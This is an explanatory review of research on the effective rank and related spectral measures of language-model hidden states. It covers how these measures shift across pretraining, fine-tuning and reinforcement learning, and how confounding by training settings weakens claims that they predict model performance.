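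This effect was largest in the early blocks of models without layer normalisation. With ReLU, the participation ratio rose by a factor of about 20 to 300 in the first two blocks. With GELU, a smoother function, the early blocks hardly changed the spectrum. The ReLU model also had a lower perplexity (2.99 against 3.22), although GELU did slightly better when both models had normalisation.

Their results do not support the idea that middle layers must work in few dimensions. A GPT-2 model with rotary position embeddings kept a higher participation ratio in its middle and deep blocks than one with no position encoding, and had lower perplexity (15.2 against 16.8). The optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, also mattered. With AdamW, the standard choice, the spectrum before the activation function collapsed in early blocks and recovered only partly after it. Muon, a newer optimiser,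 avoided most of this collapse. Of the three optimisers tested, it produced the highest participation ratio in the middle blocks and the lowest perplexity.

Jha and Reagen also found absolute correlations of at least 0.97 between the measures before the activation function and validation loss during training. Both change steadily during a run, so a strong correlation is expected. Across models with feed-forward blocks of eight different widths, most correlations with perplexity were again strong, though the correlation for spectral entropy after the activation function was only −0.57 in GeGLU, a common variant. Models with wider blocks have more directions available and usually predict better, so width alone could produce the strong correlations.

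### Choosing layers for faster decoding

In *Surfing the Activation Wave*, Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) chose layers with high entropy for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. The more proposals the large model accepts, the faster it generates text. If low entropy were a sign of useful compression, a developer might choose layers in the valley instead.

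EAGLE3, a widely used method, gives the draft model hidden states from an early, a middle and a late layer of the large model. Goel and colleagues instead searched for the set of layers whose joined hidden states had the highest matrix entropy. For Qwen3-4B, they chose layers 5, 23 and 35 in place of 2, 18 and 33. They measured entropy mainly at positions where the next token was hard to predict, which made the results vary less between prompts.

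The table shows the average number of tokens accepted per pass, for one of the four settings they tested:

| Layers given to the draft model | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 4.00 | 4.40 |
| One layer chosen by entropy | 4.24 | 4.58 |
| EAGLE3's three layers | 4.20 | 4.64 |
| Three layers chosen by entropy | 4.29 | 4.59 |

The entropy method gained about 2% over EAGLE3 on Qwen and lost about 1% on Llama. Goel and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's layers, which resemble one another so closely that the choice of layers matters less. A single well-chosen layer performed about as well as EAGLE3's three. Goel and colleagues chose that layer by entropy but required it to come from the second half of the network, because Llama's first layer also has high entropy.

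Goel and colleagues also averaged the hidden states from 200 conversations into 32 rows per layer before measuring entropy, which mostly leaves what the tokens have in common. The best set of layers for Qwen had an entropy of 0.627, or an effective rank of 1.9 out of a possible 32, compared with an effective rank of 1.6 for EAGLE3's set. As a control, they trained a draft model on a low-entropy set, layers 0, 1 and 35, which averaged 4.04 accepted tokens. That was the worst result for three layers, though slightly better than the last layer alone. Two of the control's layers are at the start of the network, so its weakness could come from their position as easily as from their entropy.

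## How the measures change during training and fine-tuning

The compression valley is a pattern across the layers of one finished model, but the geometry of a single layer also changes during training. Researchers track this change by measuring checkpoints, copies of the model saved at intervals, on the same text. Li and colleagues did so through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, and through the later stages that turn it into an assistant.

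### Three phases while the loss falls

For pretraining, they used Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and two models from AI2's open OLMo-2 family, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They ran 15,000 FineWeb passages of up to 512 tokens through each checkpoint and kept the last token's state after the last layer. These states form a dataset-level matrix, from which they computed alpha-ReQ and the eigenvalue version of effective rank. The matrix leaves out the first token, so the massive activations behind the compression valley cannot dominate it.

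The training loss fell almost steadily, but effective rank fell, rose and fell again. The first drop was short and coincided with warm-up, when the learning rate rises from near zero. At this point the models' output was almost entirely repetitive. In one sample, taken after 1,000 steps, OLMo-2 7B described a sky as "dark" dozens of times in a row.

Effective rank then grows two- to threefold while alpha-ReQ falls, during what Li and colleagues call the "entropy-seeking" phase. In the "compression-seeking" phase that follows, variance concentrates in the leading directions again, so effective rank falls and alpha-ReQ rises. There may be more than three phases, since OLMo-2 7B went through further expansion and contraction late in its training.

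The pattern also appeared in intermediate layers. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) found the same three stages in three Pythia models using the singular-value version of effective rank. This confirms the measurement, but on models that Li and colleagues had already studied. Li and colleagues note that they studied only English-language models with standard training objectives and at most 12 billion parameters.

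### Memorisation, question answering and the leading directions

To study what the Pythia models learn in each phase, Li and colleagues measured their memorisation of short phrases by comparing them with an "∞-gram" model. This model finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data, and predicts the next token by counting what followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the matching stretch was at most five tokens long 89% of the time. The rank correlation between the Pythia and ∞-gram probabilities for the right answers rose during the expansion, peaked towards its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

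Accuracy on SciQ, a set of four-option science questions, improved during both the expansion and the contraction. On TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer itself, accuracy rose abruptly at about the time memorisation levelled off, so most of the improvement came during the contraction. Li and colleagues conclude that the expansion helps models learn short-range statistics and the contraction helps them use long contexts.

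TriviaQA is a weak test of long-context ability because its questions are short and mostly require recalling a fact. Many of those facts are rare in the training text, so the models may learn them late. The scoring could also make the rise look more sudden than it was, because half-learned answers get no credit.

Across the checkpoints of each Pythia model with at least a billion parameters, SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with effective rank (−0.64 to −0.89) and positively with alpha-ReQ (0.67 to 0.84). Lower rank went with better performance, the opposite of what Garrido and colleagues found among image models. But two quantities that both trend over a single training run can correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated, and accuracy and effective rank rose together during the expansion.

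Li and colleagues also removed directions from the hidden states and tested the models on SciQ again. Guessing would score 0.25.

| Model | Unchanged | Top 10 directions removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

They take this as support for measures that use the whole spectrum. The experiment does show that ten or even fifty directions are far too few. However, it also shows that the models can do without the leading ten, which the eigenvalue version of effective rank weights most heavily. If the contraction packed useful information into the leading directions, removing them should have done more damage.

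### A toy model of the phases

To explain the phases, Li and colleagues built a model simple enough to analyse. It multiplies an input $x$ by a matrix $\theta$ to get a feature vector with two coordinates, which stands in for the last hidden state. It then multiplies this vector by a weight matrix $W$, which has one column per class, to get a score for each class. The classes stand in for vocabulary tokens. The model applies a softmax to the scores, and training minimises cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models.

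Let $F$ hold the feature vectors of all the examples, one per row. After a linear approximation of the loss, gradient descent changes the two matrices at the rates

$$\dot F = -\eta A W^\top \qquad \dot W = -\eta F^\top A$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ holds the prediction errors. An entry of $A$ is the predicted probability of a class, minus 1 if that class is the right one. Each feature vector therefore moves towards the weights of its own class and away from those of classes that the model wrongly considers likely.

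These equations make $F^\top F$ and $WW^\top$ change at the same rate. If the two matrices start out equal, they stay equal, so the features and the weights share the same directions and the same singular values. Each singular value then follows

$$\dot\sigma_i = -\eta\, g_i\, \sigma_i$$

where $g_i$ measures how strongly the prediction errors line up with direction $i$. At the start, the most common class sets the scale of $g_i$, so the model learns common classes first.

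In the simulation, the common classes separate during the initial phase. The model then spreads their features further apart, which makes its predictions more confident and raises effective rank. The rare classes begin to separate last. With only two dimensions, no unused direction is left, so the model separates them along directions already in use. The larger singular value grows faster than the smaller one, and effective rank falls.

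Li and colleagues attribute the contraction to singular values growing in proportion to their size, but proportional growth alone cannot cause it. If singular values of 2 and 1 both grow by 10%, they become 2.2 and 1.1, and their shares of the total stay the same. For effective rank to fall, $g_i$ has to favour the leading direction. This evidently happens in the simulation, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

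The control experiments are more convincing, because each removes one ingredient:

| Change to the toy model | Effect on effective rank |
|---|---|
| All classes equally common | Keeps rising after the initial phase |
| Three dimensions for four classes | Keeps rising after the initial phase |
| Squared error instead of cross-entropy | Rises, then soon levels off |

The contraction disappeared in three cases, while the earlier expansion remained. When the classes were equally frequent, the model had no rare classes to learn late. With three dimensions, four classes had enough room, since four points can all be equally far apart, like the corners of a tetrahedron. With squared error and unequal frequencies, the model learned only the most common classes.

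Language models usually meet both conditions, because some tokens are much more common than others and the vocabulary is many times larger than the hidden state. Besides analysing Pythia, Billa trained small transformers that are exceptions, because their hidden states have 128 to 1,024 coordinates and their vocabulary has only 41 characters. Billa describes a collapse and a recovery in these small models, and the full three-stage pattern in Pythia. Both results match the toy model's predictions, although Billa did not design the experiments to test them.

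### Whether the collapse announces a new ability

Billa mainly asked whether changes in geometry come before changes in behaviour. The small transformers, with 405,000 to 151 million parameters, learned eight tasks at once, from copying characters to multiplication. For each task, Billa computed RankMe on the last-layer states of 200 examples, and counted the task as learned once accuracy stayed at 50% or more for three checkpoints in a row.

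Billa found that RankMe, a measure of effective rank, collapsed within the first 1,000 training steps for every task in every model. For modular arithmetic, it fell to about 2 regardless of model size. In all 32 combinations of task and model that Billa checked, the collapse was strongest near the output and weakest in the early layers, so the last layer's curve overstates the collapse in earlier layers.

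On the hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication), RankMe always reached its minimum before the model learned the task. Billa calls this minimum a reliable precursor, but the order is almost guaranteed because the minimum comes so early and the hard tasks are by definition the ones that take longest to learn. At medium difficulty, they took between 2,600 and 6,900 steps to learn. The smallest model's rank also collapsed on multiplication, yet the model never learned the hardest level of that task. Billa accepts that RankMe cannot be used to predict which of several tasks a model will learn first.

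The probes are more informative because, at some checkpoints, a linear classifier could recover the right answer from the hidden states even though the model still answered wrongly. However, such a probe needs labelled answers, and researchers use effective rank to avoid needing them.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further in several stages. Tülu 3.1, an assistant that AI2 built from Llama 3.1 8B, went through three:

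- Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on prompts paired with good answers.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with a fixed copy of the model.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lets the model write its own answers. A program checks them, for example against the known solution to a mathematics problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

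Li and colleagues found that effective rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning and DPO and fell steadily during RLVR. They attribute the rise under DPO to its loss, which has the same form as the contrastive losses that raise effective rank in image models. The stages also use different learning rates and other settings, which can change effective rank by themselves.

They suggest that supervised fine-tuning raises rank because the model memorises individual examples, which should make it depend more on the particular dataset. To test this, they fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B on a dataset of helpful and harmless answers from Anthropic. Starting from a later checkpoint lowered the loss on held-out examples from that dataset, but not on a second dataset of instructions. They then compared each model with one fine-tuned from the same checkpoint on the second dataset. An automatic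 judge chose the model trained on Anthropic's data 14% of the time for early checkpoints and 9% for late ones, so the choice of dataset mattered more after longer pretraining.

Later checkpoints also had higher effective rank, and Li and colleagues link the sensitivity to this higher rank. The experiment cannot separate the effect of rank from that of longer pretraining, which changes much else in a model. A better test would compare checkpoints with similar amounts of pretraining but different ranks.

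For RLVR, they measured how well the model solved problems when it had several attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. They sampled $N = 512$ answers per problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and averaged

$$1 - \binom{N-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

over the problems. The ratio is the probability that $k$ answers drawn from the 512 are all wrong.

Training can raise a model's pass@$k$ at small $k$ and lower it at large $k$. Suppose that before training, the model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. Its pass@16 is about 28% and its pass@256 about 99%. If training raises its success rate to 50% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, both figures become 50%.

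Tülu showed a similar pattern on AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model did better than its starting point at pass@16 but worse at pass@256. Li and colleagues interpret the lower effective rank as a sign that the model explores fewer kinds of solution, though they describe their findings as mainly correlational. The correlation here comes from a single training run. They also measured rank on web pages, so the fall shows that the model represents web text in fewer directions, but does not establish that its solutions to mathematics problems became less varied.

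How much effective rank changes during fine-tuning can depend heavily on the input used to measure it. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) tracked effective rank during fine-tuning of a 28-layer language model on time series. Averaged over layers, effective rank fell only moderately on time series but collapsed on ordinary text. On time series, it rose in the middle layers and fell in the early and late ones, so measuring only the last layer would have missed the rise.

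### Conflicting evidence on reinforcement learning

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities. According to *Capsule Lens* (2026), some studies find that it only makes the model favour solutions it could already produce, while others find that long training extends the range of problems it can solve. A consistent fall in effective rank would be evidence for the first view, but later measurements are mixed.

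Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen and Llama models on 8,000 mathematics problems with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm. They measured the singular-value version of effective rank on the models' own answers. Within a single answer, effective rank rose during training for Qwen and fell for Llama. They also averaged each answer into one vector and measured effective rank across answers, which tended to rise.

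These results don't directly contradict those of Li and colleagues, because the text, the matrix and the formula all differ. A change in answer length could also produce either trend, because it changes the number of rows in the matrix. Computing both versions of the measure on the same checkpoints, with answers cut to equal length, would show how much of the disagreement is real.

The pass@k results of Huang and colleagues also fit poorly with the idea that falling rank means less exploration. Averaged over five benchmarks with 16 to 256 attempts, GRPO lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B, whose answers gained rank, from 76.5% to 74.7%, and raised that of Llama-3.2-3B, whose answers lost rank, from 59.0% to 61.2%. This evidence is weak because some of the benchmarks have only about 30 problems, but it points the opposite way from the Tülu result.

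Any such change also has to be larger than the difference between two runs of the same training. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) checked this for Qwen3-1.7B in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, but they compared pairs of features rather than rank. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state down into a small number of active features, to find which features in layer 14 were active together with which in layer 22, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs for each model. The distance between two models is the share of their combined pairs that appear in only one of them.

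| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 |

Only supervised fine-tuning changed the model by clearly more than its reruns differed from one another. The GRPO runs were short, so a longer run like Tülu's might well have a detectable effect. But Li and colleagues followed only one run of each stage, so the RLVR stage would have to be repeated with different random seeds to show whether the fall in rank is reproducible.

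Chen and colleagues also found that the connections were heavily concentrated on a few features after GRPO, and equally so in the base model, where 1% of the active features in layer 22 received 42.7% of the total connection weight. Every comparison should include the base model, because without it this concentration could easily be mistaken for an effect of reinforcement learning.

Other studies also found that supervised fine-tuning changes a model's internal geometry more than reinforcement learning does. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found many features unique to the fine-tuned model but few unique to the model trained by reinforcement learning. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning substantially moved the low-dimensional subspaces associated with repetition and with sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with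 the user. Reward-based training mostly preserved these subspaces but changed how the model used them.

Effective rank can miss such changes completely, because a rotation leaves it unchanged.

*GRRR* (2026) compared weight matrices before and after 29 training stages, such as the one from a base model to its fine-tuned version. It found that both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning left the singular values almost unchanged. In one case, the stable rank fell by 0.60 after supervised fine-tuning and was still 0.60 below the base model's after reinforcement learning. These changes are tiny, since the stable rank of the original weights was typically between 109 and 184.

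The spectrum of the hidden states can change a great deal even if the singular values of the weight matrices stay the same. Suppose that the hidden states have standard deviations of 10 and 1 along two directions, and that a weight matrix with singular values of 10 and 1 stretches one direction tenfold and leaves the other unchanged. If it stretches the wider direction, the output has standard deviations of 100 and 1 and an effective rank close to 1. If training rotates the matrix so that it stretches the narrower direction instead, the output has standard deviations of 10 and 10 and an effective rank of 2.

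*Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a contrary claim about supervised fine-tuning. It reports that effective rank fell from 74% of its maximum to 58% over four successive rounds, on general instructions, mathematics, code and safety. This evidence is weak because the paper gives little detail about the measurements and the values are implausibly high. Wang measured the same eigenvalue version of effective rank at only 19% of its maximum on the last layer of Qwen3-0.6B.

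### Training for a higher rank

If low rank harms a model, rewarding higher rank during training should help. *Seq-VCR* (2024) aims to improve reasoning by preventing collapse in a transformer's intermediate representations. Liu and colleagues propose a penalty on the average squared cosine between different hidden states in a batch, after centring. If every vector has length 1, the average squared cosine over all pairs, including each vector with itself, equals one divided by the participation ratio of the uncentred matrix, so lowering the penalty raises the participation ratio of the rescaled states. The penalty ignores length, so a single very long vector cannot dominate it.

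Huang and colleagues' method, VERL, changes the reward signal instead. GRPO calculates an advantage for each answer by subtracting the average reward for the same prompt from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. VERL adds a bonus to the advantage if the answer's effective rank, or the growth of that rank during the answer, is above its recent average. In the best setting, the bonus is at most half the size of the advantage, so it can reduce the penalty for a wrong answer but can't turn it into a reward.

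| Model and training | One attempt, 15 benchmarks | Many attempts, 5 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO | 41.4% | 61.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO with VERL | 43.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 57.7% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO with VERL | 59.8% | 78.4% |

The gains with one attempt are less reliable than they look, because about 70% of Qwen's improvement comes from a single benchmark. On that benchmark, part of a Chinese university entrance exam, accuracy rose from 14.3% (2 of 14 problems) to 35.7% (5 of 14). Without it, the average gain is about 0.6 points. The gains with many attempts are larger and fit the aim of encouraging varied solutions, but they don't show that rank is responsible, since softer penalties for some wrong answers could preserve variety on their own. A random bonus of the same size would be a good control.

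Huang and colleagues also found that wrong answers often had higher effective rank than correct ones, so a higher rank is not always better. When Rudman and Eickhoff raised or lowered the participation ratio during fine-tuning, lowering it usually gave better results. In *Force without transmission*, rewarding rank did not reverse a collapse at all. Whether rewarding rank helps seems to depend on the task and on why the rank was low.

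## Whether the measures predict a model's performance

Small Pythia models get worse late in training, at about the time their output geometry collapses. This is the best-known evidence that a low effective rank makes language models weak, which would let developers spot weak models without testing them on labelled tasks. But batch size, weight decay and other training settings affect both geometry and performance, so the two can be correlated even if neither affects the other.

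### Small models that get worse late in training

*Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on 50,000 tokens from the Pile, the models' training corpus. In models with up to 410 million parameters, the loss rose again late in training, a pattern researchers call saturation. Pythia-160M scored 79.6% on SciQ at its best checkpoint but 73.4% at its last.

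The average cosine between the last layer's hidden states rose abruptly, but only in models with 160 million parameters or fewer. At about the same time, the singular values of the unembedding matrix, which turns the last hidden state into a score for each vocabulary entry, became nearly equal, and then one grew far larger than the rest. The matrix's effective rank was therefore close to its maximum just before the collapse, so a high value at that point would have been falsely reassuring.

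van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine more copies of each Pythia model from 14 to 410 million parameters, with different random seeds. Benchmark accuracy dropped late in training at every size except 410 million, so the decline is not an accident of one run. But all the copies used the same training recipe, so they cannot show whether another recipe would avoid it.

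Godey and colleagues blame the "softmax bottleneck". If hidden states have $d$ coordinates, the matrix of scores for all contexts and vocabulary entries has rank at most $d$, which may be too low to match the true next-token probabilities. To test this, they froze several models and trained new unembedding matrices with a capped rank. Predictions became noticeably worse once the cap was below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model, and Pythia-160M's hidden states have only 768 coordinates.

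Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, argue that a narrow output layer also slows learning. The training signal starts with one number for each vocabulary entry and passes back through the unembedding matrix, which blocks every component outside a $d$-dimensional subspace. In models from GPT-2 to Qwen3, the blocked part had 95–99% of the full signal's norm. Because the two parts are orthogonal, the part that got through still had about 14–31% of that norm.

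They then trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters that differed only in the cap on the unembedding matrix's rank, which ranged from 32 to 4,096. The model with the highest cap needed 700 million tokens to match the loss of the model with the lowest cap after 11 billion, a 16-fold difference.

This experiment is good causal evidence that a narrow output layer is harmful, but it does not show that a low effective rank is harmful, because it concerns exact rank. A matrix with a low effective rank can still have thousands of weak directions that the model uses.

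### Diff-eRank

In *Diff-eRank* (2024), Wei, Tan and colleagues proposed a score that is better when effective rank falls further during training. They reasoned that training removes redundant information, so a better model should have a much lower effective rank than its untrained version.

The calculation uses the prompt-level matrix after the last layer. It subtracts the average token, rescales every row to length 1 and forms the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. With $H$ for matrix entropy, the score is

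$$\Delta\text{eRank} = \exp H(\Sigma_{\text{untrained}}) - \exp H(\Sigma_{\text{trained}})$$

For a set of texts, each entropy is first averaged over the texts.

Wei and colleagues tested the score on OPT, a family of open models from Meta:

| OPT model | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA accuracy | 27.6% | 33.2% | 37.0% | 36.0% | 36.6% |
| OpenBookQA Diff-eRank | 1.41 | 2.14 | 2.34 | 2.28 | 3.03 |
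| PIQA accuracy | 61.9% | 71.4% | 73.3% | 75.6% | 76.7% |
| PIQA Diff-eRank | 4.65 | 6.29 | 6.77 | 6.95 | 7.27 |

Across five models from one family, the score mostly rises with accuracy, but both also rise with model size, so the number of parameters would predict accuracy about as well. The one large mismatch is on OpenBookQA, where the score grew by a third between the last two models while accuracy hardly changed. A larger score can also come from a higher rank in the untrained model, so it does not always mean that the trained model compresses more.

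### A test with 108 models

Separating geometry from size and training requires models that differ in controlled ways. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, 2026) trained 108 models similar to AI2's OLMo, with 4 to 75 million parameters (not counting embeddings) and hidden states of 64 to 768 coordinates. They varied the batch size, the amount of data, the learning rate, how far the learning rate fell by the end, and the weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. All five groups of experiments include the same baseline, so the 18 models of each size cover 14 distinct settings.

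The study's main measure was the singular-value version of effective rank, computed on the unembedding matrix and divided by its maximum. The study also computed effective rank on the last token's hidden states after the last layer. The table shows rank correlations with loss, so a negative number means that higher effective rank went with better performance. The adjusted columns control for the training settings.

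| Loss measured on | Unembedding, raw | Unembedding, adjusted | Hidden states, raw | Hidden states, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (training distribution) | −0.70 | −0.13 | 0.77 | −0.12 |
| Program code (different distribution) | −0.67 | −0.13 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| The Pile, after quantisation | −0.69 | −0.21 | 0.73 | −0.07 |
| Mathematical text, after fine-tuning on it | −0.64 | −0.18 | 0.91 | −0.31 |
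| The Pile, after the same fine-tuning | −0.63 | −0.18 | 0.88 | −0.05 |

The raw correlations are strong, but only two of the ten adjusted ones are statistically significant (−0.21 and −0.31). When Pile loss was predicted from model size, compute and data, adding either version of effective rank explained less than 1% more of the variance.

Effective rank is only loosely related to loss across individual models. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, the effective rank of the unembedding matrix ranged from 40% to 80% of its maximum. Among the smallest models with a loss near 6.5, it ranged from 10% to 80%. The worst-performing models did not have the lowest effective rank, and a model's loss on the Pile predicted its loss on code much better than effective rank did.

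Effective rank predicted performance best under quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits. Some of the smallest models had a very low effective rank and good loss, but became much worse when quantised. A likely reason is that the rows of a matrix with very low effective rank share a large component, and coarse rounding erases the small differences that distinguish the tokens. The pattern was weaker in the 28-million-parameter models and inconsistent in the largest.

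After fine-tuning, models had similar losses on the Pile regardless of their original effective rank, so effective rank did not predict the amount of forgetting. The models trained with the weakest weight decay had the most collapsed unembedding matrices, yet tended to have the lowest Pile loss after fine-tuning.

For hidden states, the raw correlations were strong but in the opposite direction, so higher rank went with higher loss. Model size probably explains this, since narrow models can fill a larger share of their few coordinates and also predict worse. Adjusting linearly for only size and data reduced the correlation on the Pile from 0.77 to −0.01. Hidden-state rank also varied much less than unembedding rank, and the two sometimes moved in opposite directions. For example, keeping the learning rate higher at the end of training raised the unembedding rank and lowered the hidden-state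 rank.

Li and colleagues found that memorisation increased as the rank of the hidden states grew. Kulkarni and colleagues cite them for the opposite, that low rank is linked to memorisation and high rank to generalisation. Rank and SciQ accuracy were negatively correlated in Pythia and also in OLMo-2 1B, where the correlation was −0.62.

### Cosine similarity and isotropy

The other measures did no better in these models. The average cosine between rows of the unembedding matrix had a raw correlation of 0.60 with Pile loss and an adjusted correlation of −0.17. For the average cosine between hidden states, the correlations were 0.39 and −0.03. The correlation for the unembedding matrix's partition-function score remained significant after adjustment on the Pile, at −0.28, but not on code.

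Lengthening every vector lowers the partition-function score, so Kulkarni and colleagues are wrong to describe it as independent of vector length. They found that the score rose with weight decay. Stronger weight decay tends to shorten the vectors, which would raise the score even if their directions stayed the same.

The formula they give for "IsoScore" also differs from the one Rudman and colleagues proposed, and it simplifies to matrix entropy divided by its maximum. One of their smallest models scored 0.17, which corresponds to an effective rank of about 2 out of 64. Their main measure, which uses singular values, gave an effective rank of 31 for the same matrix.

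### How training settings create a correlation

Imagine a diagram with one arrow from training settings to effective rank and another from training settings to loss. Even with no arrow between rank and loss, the two will be correlated across models trained with different settings. This is confounding, and the direction of the correlation depends on which setting varies:

| Change in training | Effective rank of unembedding matrix | Loss |
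|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Rises | Falls, then rises |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Rises in the smallest models, can fall in larger ones |
| Higher learning rate at the end | Rises | Rises |
| More data | Rises | Falls |

Higher effective rank accompanies better performance when the amount of data varies, but worse performance when the final learning rate varies. The data experiment is also confounded, because Kulkarni and colleagues increased the batch size from 32 to 512 as they increased the data from 8 to 128 billion tokens, and larger batches raise the rank on their own.

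They attribute the effect of batch size to frequent tokens, which dominate the updates from small batches and push many rows of the matrix in similar directions. Larger batches average over more tokens, which weakens this push. Very large batches can still give worse loss, perhaps because the learning rate was not adjusted for them.

Architecture can also be a confounder. Using the same matrix for input and output raised effective rank at all three model sizes tested, but the loss did not always improve. Effective rank rose from 74% to 81% in the 28-million-parameter model, where the loss worsened from 4.97 to 5.00, and from 85% to 88% in the 75-million-parameter model, where the loss improved from 4.62 to 4.59.

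Controlling for the settings removes the correlation they create, but can also hide a real effect. If larger batches improved loss by raising effective rank, controlling for batch size would remove most of the correlation between rank and loss even though rank affected loss. The weak adjusted correlations therefore show that effective rank adds little to a prediction once the settings are known. To find out whether rank affects loss, researchers would have to change it directly while keeping everything else the same.

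Comparing models that differ only in their random seed is another way to avoid this confounding. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) compared 25 such models and found that other measures of their representations predicted which ones would do better after fine-tuning. The PolyPythias runs would allow a similar test of effective rank.

### Low rank without a late decline

Kulkarni and colleagues also tested whether low rank explains saturation. They trained a 14-million-parameter OLMo model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M, except that its attention and feed-forward blocks ran one after the other instead of in parallel. Pythia's loss rose near the end of training as the effective rank of its unembedding matrix dropped sharply. Neither happened in the OLMo model. Saturation is therefore not inevitable in a model this small, although one pair of runs is not enough to establish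 that the parallel blocks caused it in Pythia.

A second OLMo model, trained on 8 billion tokens with a batch size of 32, ended with a much lower effective rank but no rise in loss. This shows that a gradual fall in rank does not immediately harm a model, but the run may have been too short for a late decline in performance to appear. In the PolyPythias runs, which used about 2 million tokens per step, accuracy dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000. That is roughly 20 to 200 billion tokens into training, well beyond the length of the low-rank run.

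They conclude that low effective rank is neither necessary nor sufficient for saturation. The low-rank run is some evidence that it is not sufficient. To show that it is not necessary, they would need a model that gets worse while its rank stays high, and none of their examples does this.

### Larger models

It is unclear how far these results apply to large models. The widest of the 108 models had hidden states with 768 coordinates, while large models have several thousand, and the softmax bottleneck seems to ease at about 1,000. Effective rank also varied less with batch size in the wider models, so training settings may distort it less at larger scales. But confounding doesn't depend on size, so a correlation across models with different training settings is weak evidence for a geometric measure in large models too.

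*On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers more favourable evidence from models with up to 14 billion parameters. Dispersion is one minus the average cosine between hidden states. The researchers grouped 100,000 passages by how well a model predicted them, and found that the last layer's states were more spread out for passages the model predicted better. They found this in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, but they were comparing texts within each model, not one model with another.

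To rank models, they switched to the rows of the unembedding matrix. They added the average distance between digits to the average distance between digits and ordinary words, and this sum correctly ranked nine Qwen models by mathematics accuracy. However, the models differed in size and in how much mathematics they were trained on, and either difference could affect both the distances and the accuracy. Dispersion also had a correlation above 0.90 with performance across 30 checkpoints of OLMo-7B, but all 30 came from a single training run.

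The paper's most direct evidence comes from an extra loss term that pushes hidden states apart. After 1,000 steps of training GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text, the term lowered perplexity from 111.3 to 108.2 at one learning rate and from 83.0 to 82.0 at half that rate. Halving the learning rate helped about nine times as much as adding the term at the higher rate. Training on Wikipedia and code together produced larger gains, with Wikipedia perplexity falling from 166.9 to 155.2 at the lower rate. These runs were so short that the benefit might disappear with full training.

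### Latent Performance Profiling

A newer proposal uses activations to describe how models differ, alongside their benchmark scores. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, profile each model with three numbers. They run 100 instruction texts through the model, cut to lengths between 20 and 150 tokens, and record:

- the lowest average uncertainty about the next token at any length, called the entropy floor
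- the highest eigenvalue version of effective rank at any length
- the highest participation ratio at any length

The last two use the centred last-layer states of all tokens, pooled across the texts. The entropy floor comes from the model's output probabilities, so it does not measure hidden-state geometry.

Chakraborty and colleagues compared eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, five of them from the Qwen family. Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B scored similarly on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, but Qwen-3B's hidden states had a much lower effective rank and participation ratio. The researchers interpret this as a difference in internal strategy. The difference could also come from training choices that have little to do with how the models solve the tasks.

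All nine correlations between the three numbers and three benchmarks were negative, from about −0.32 to −0.75. Only the one between the entropy floor and BBH was statistically significant, and its significance was not corrected for running nine tests. The effective rank and participation ratio are divided by the number of coordinates (or of tokens, if that is smaller). A participation ratio of 50 becomes 0.05 in a model with 1,000 coordinates and 0.01 in one with 5,000. Wider models usually score higher on benchmarks, so this division alone could produce a negative correlation.

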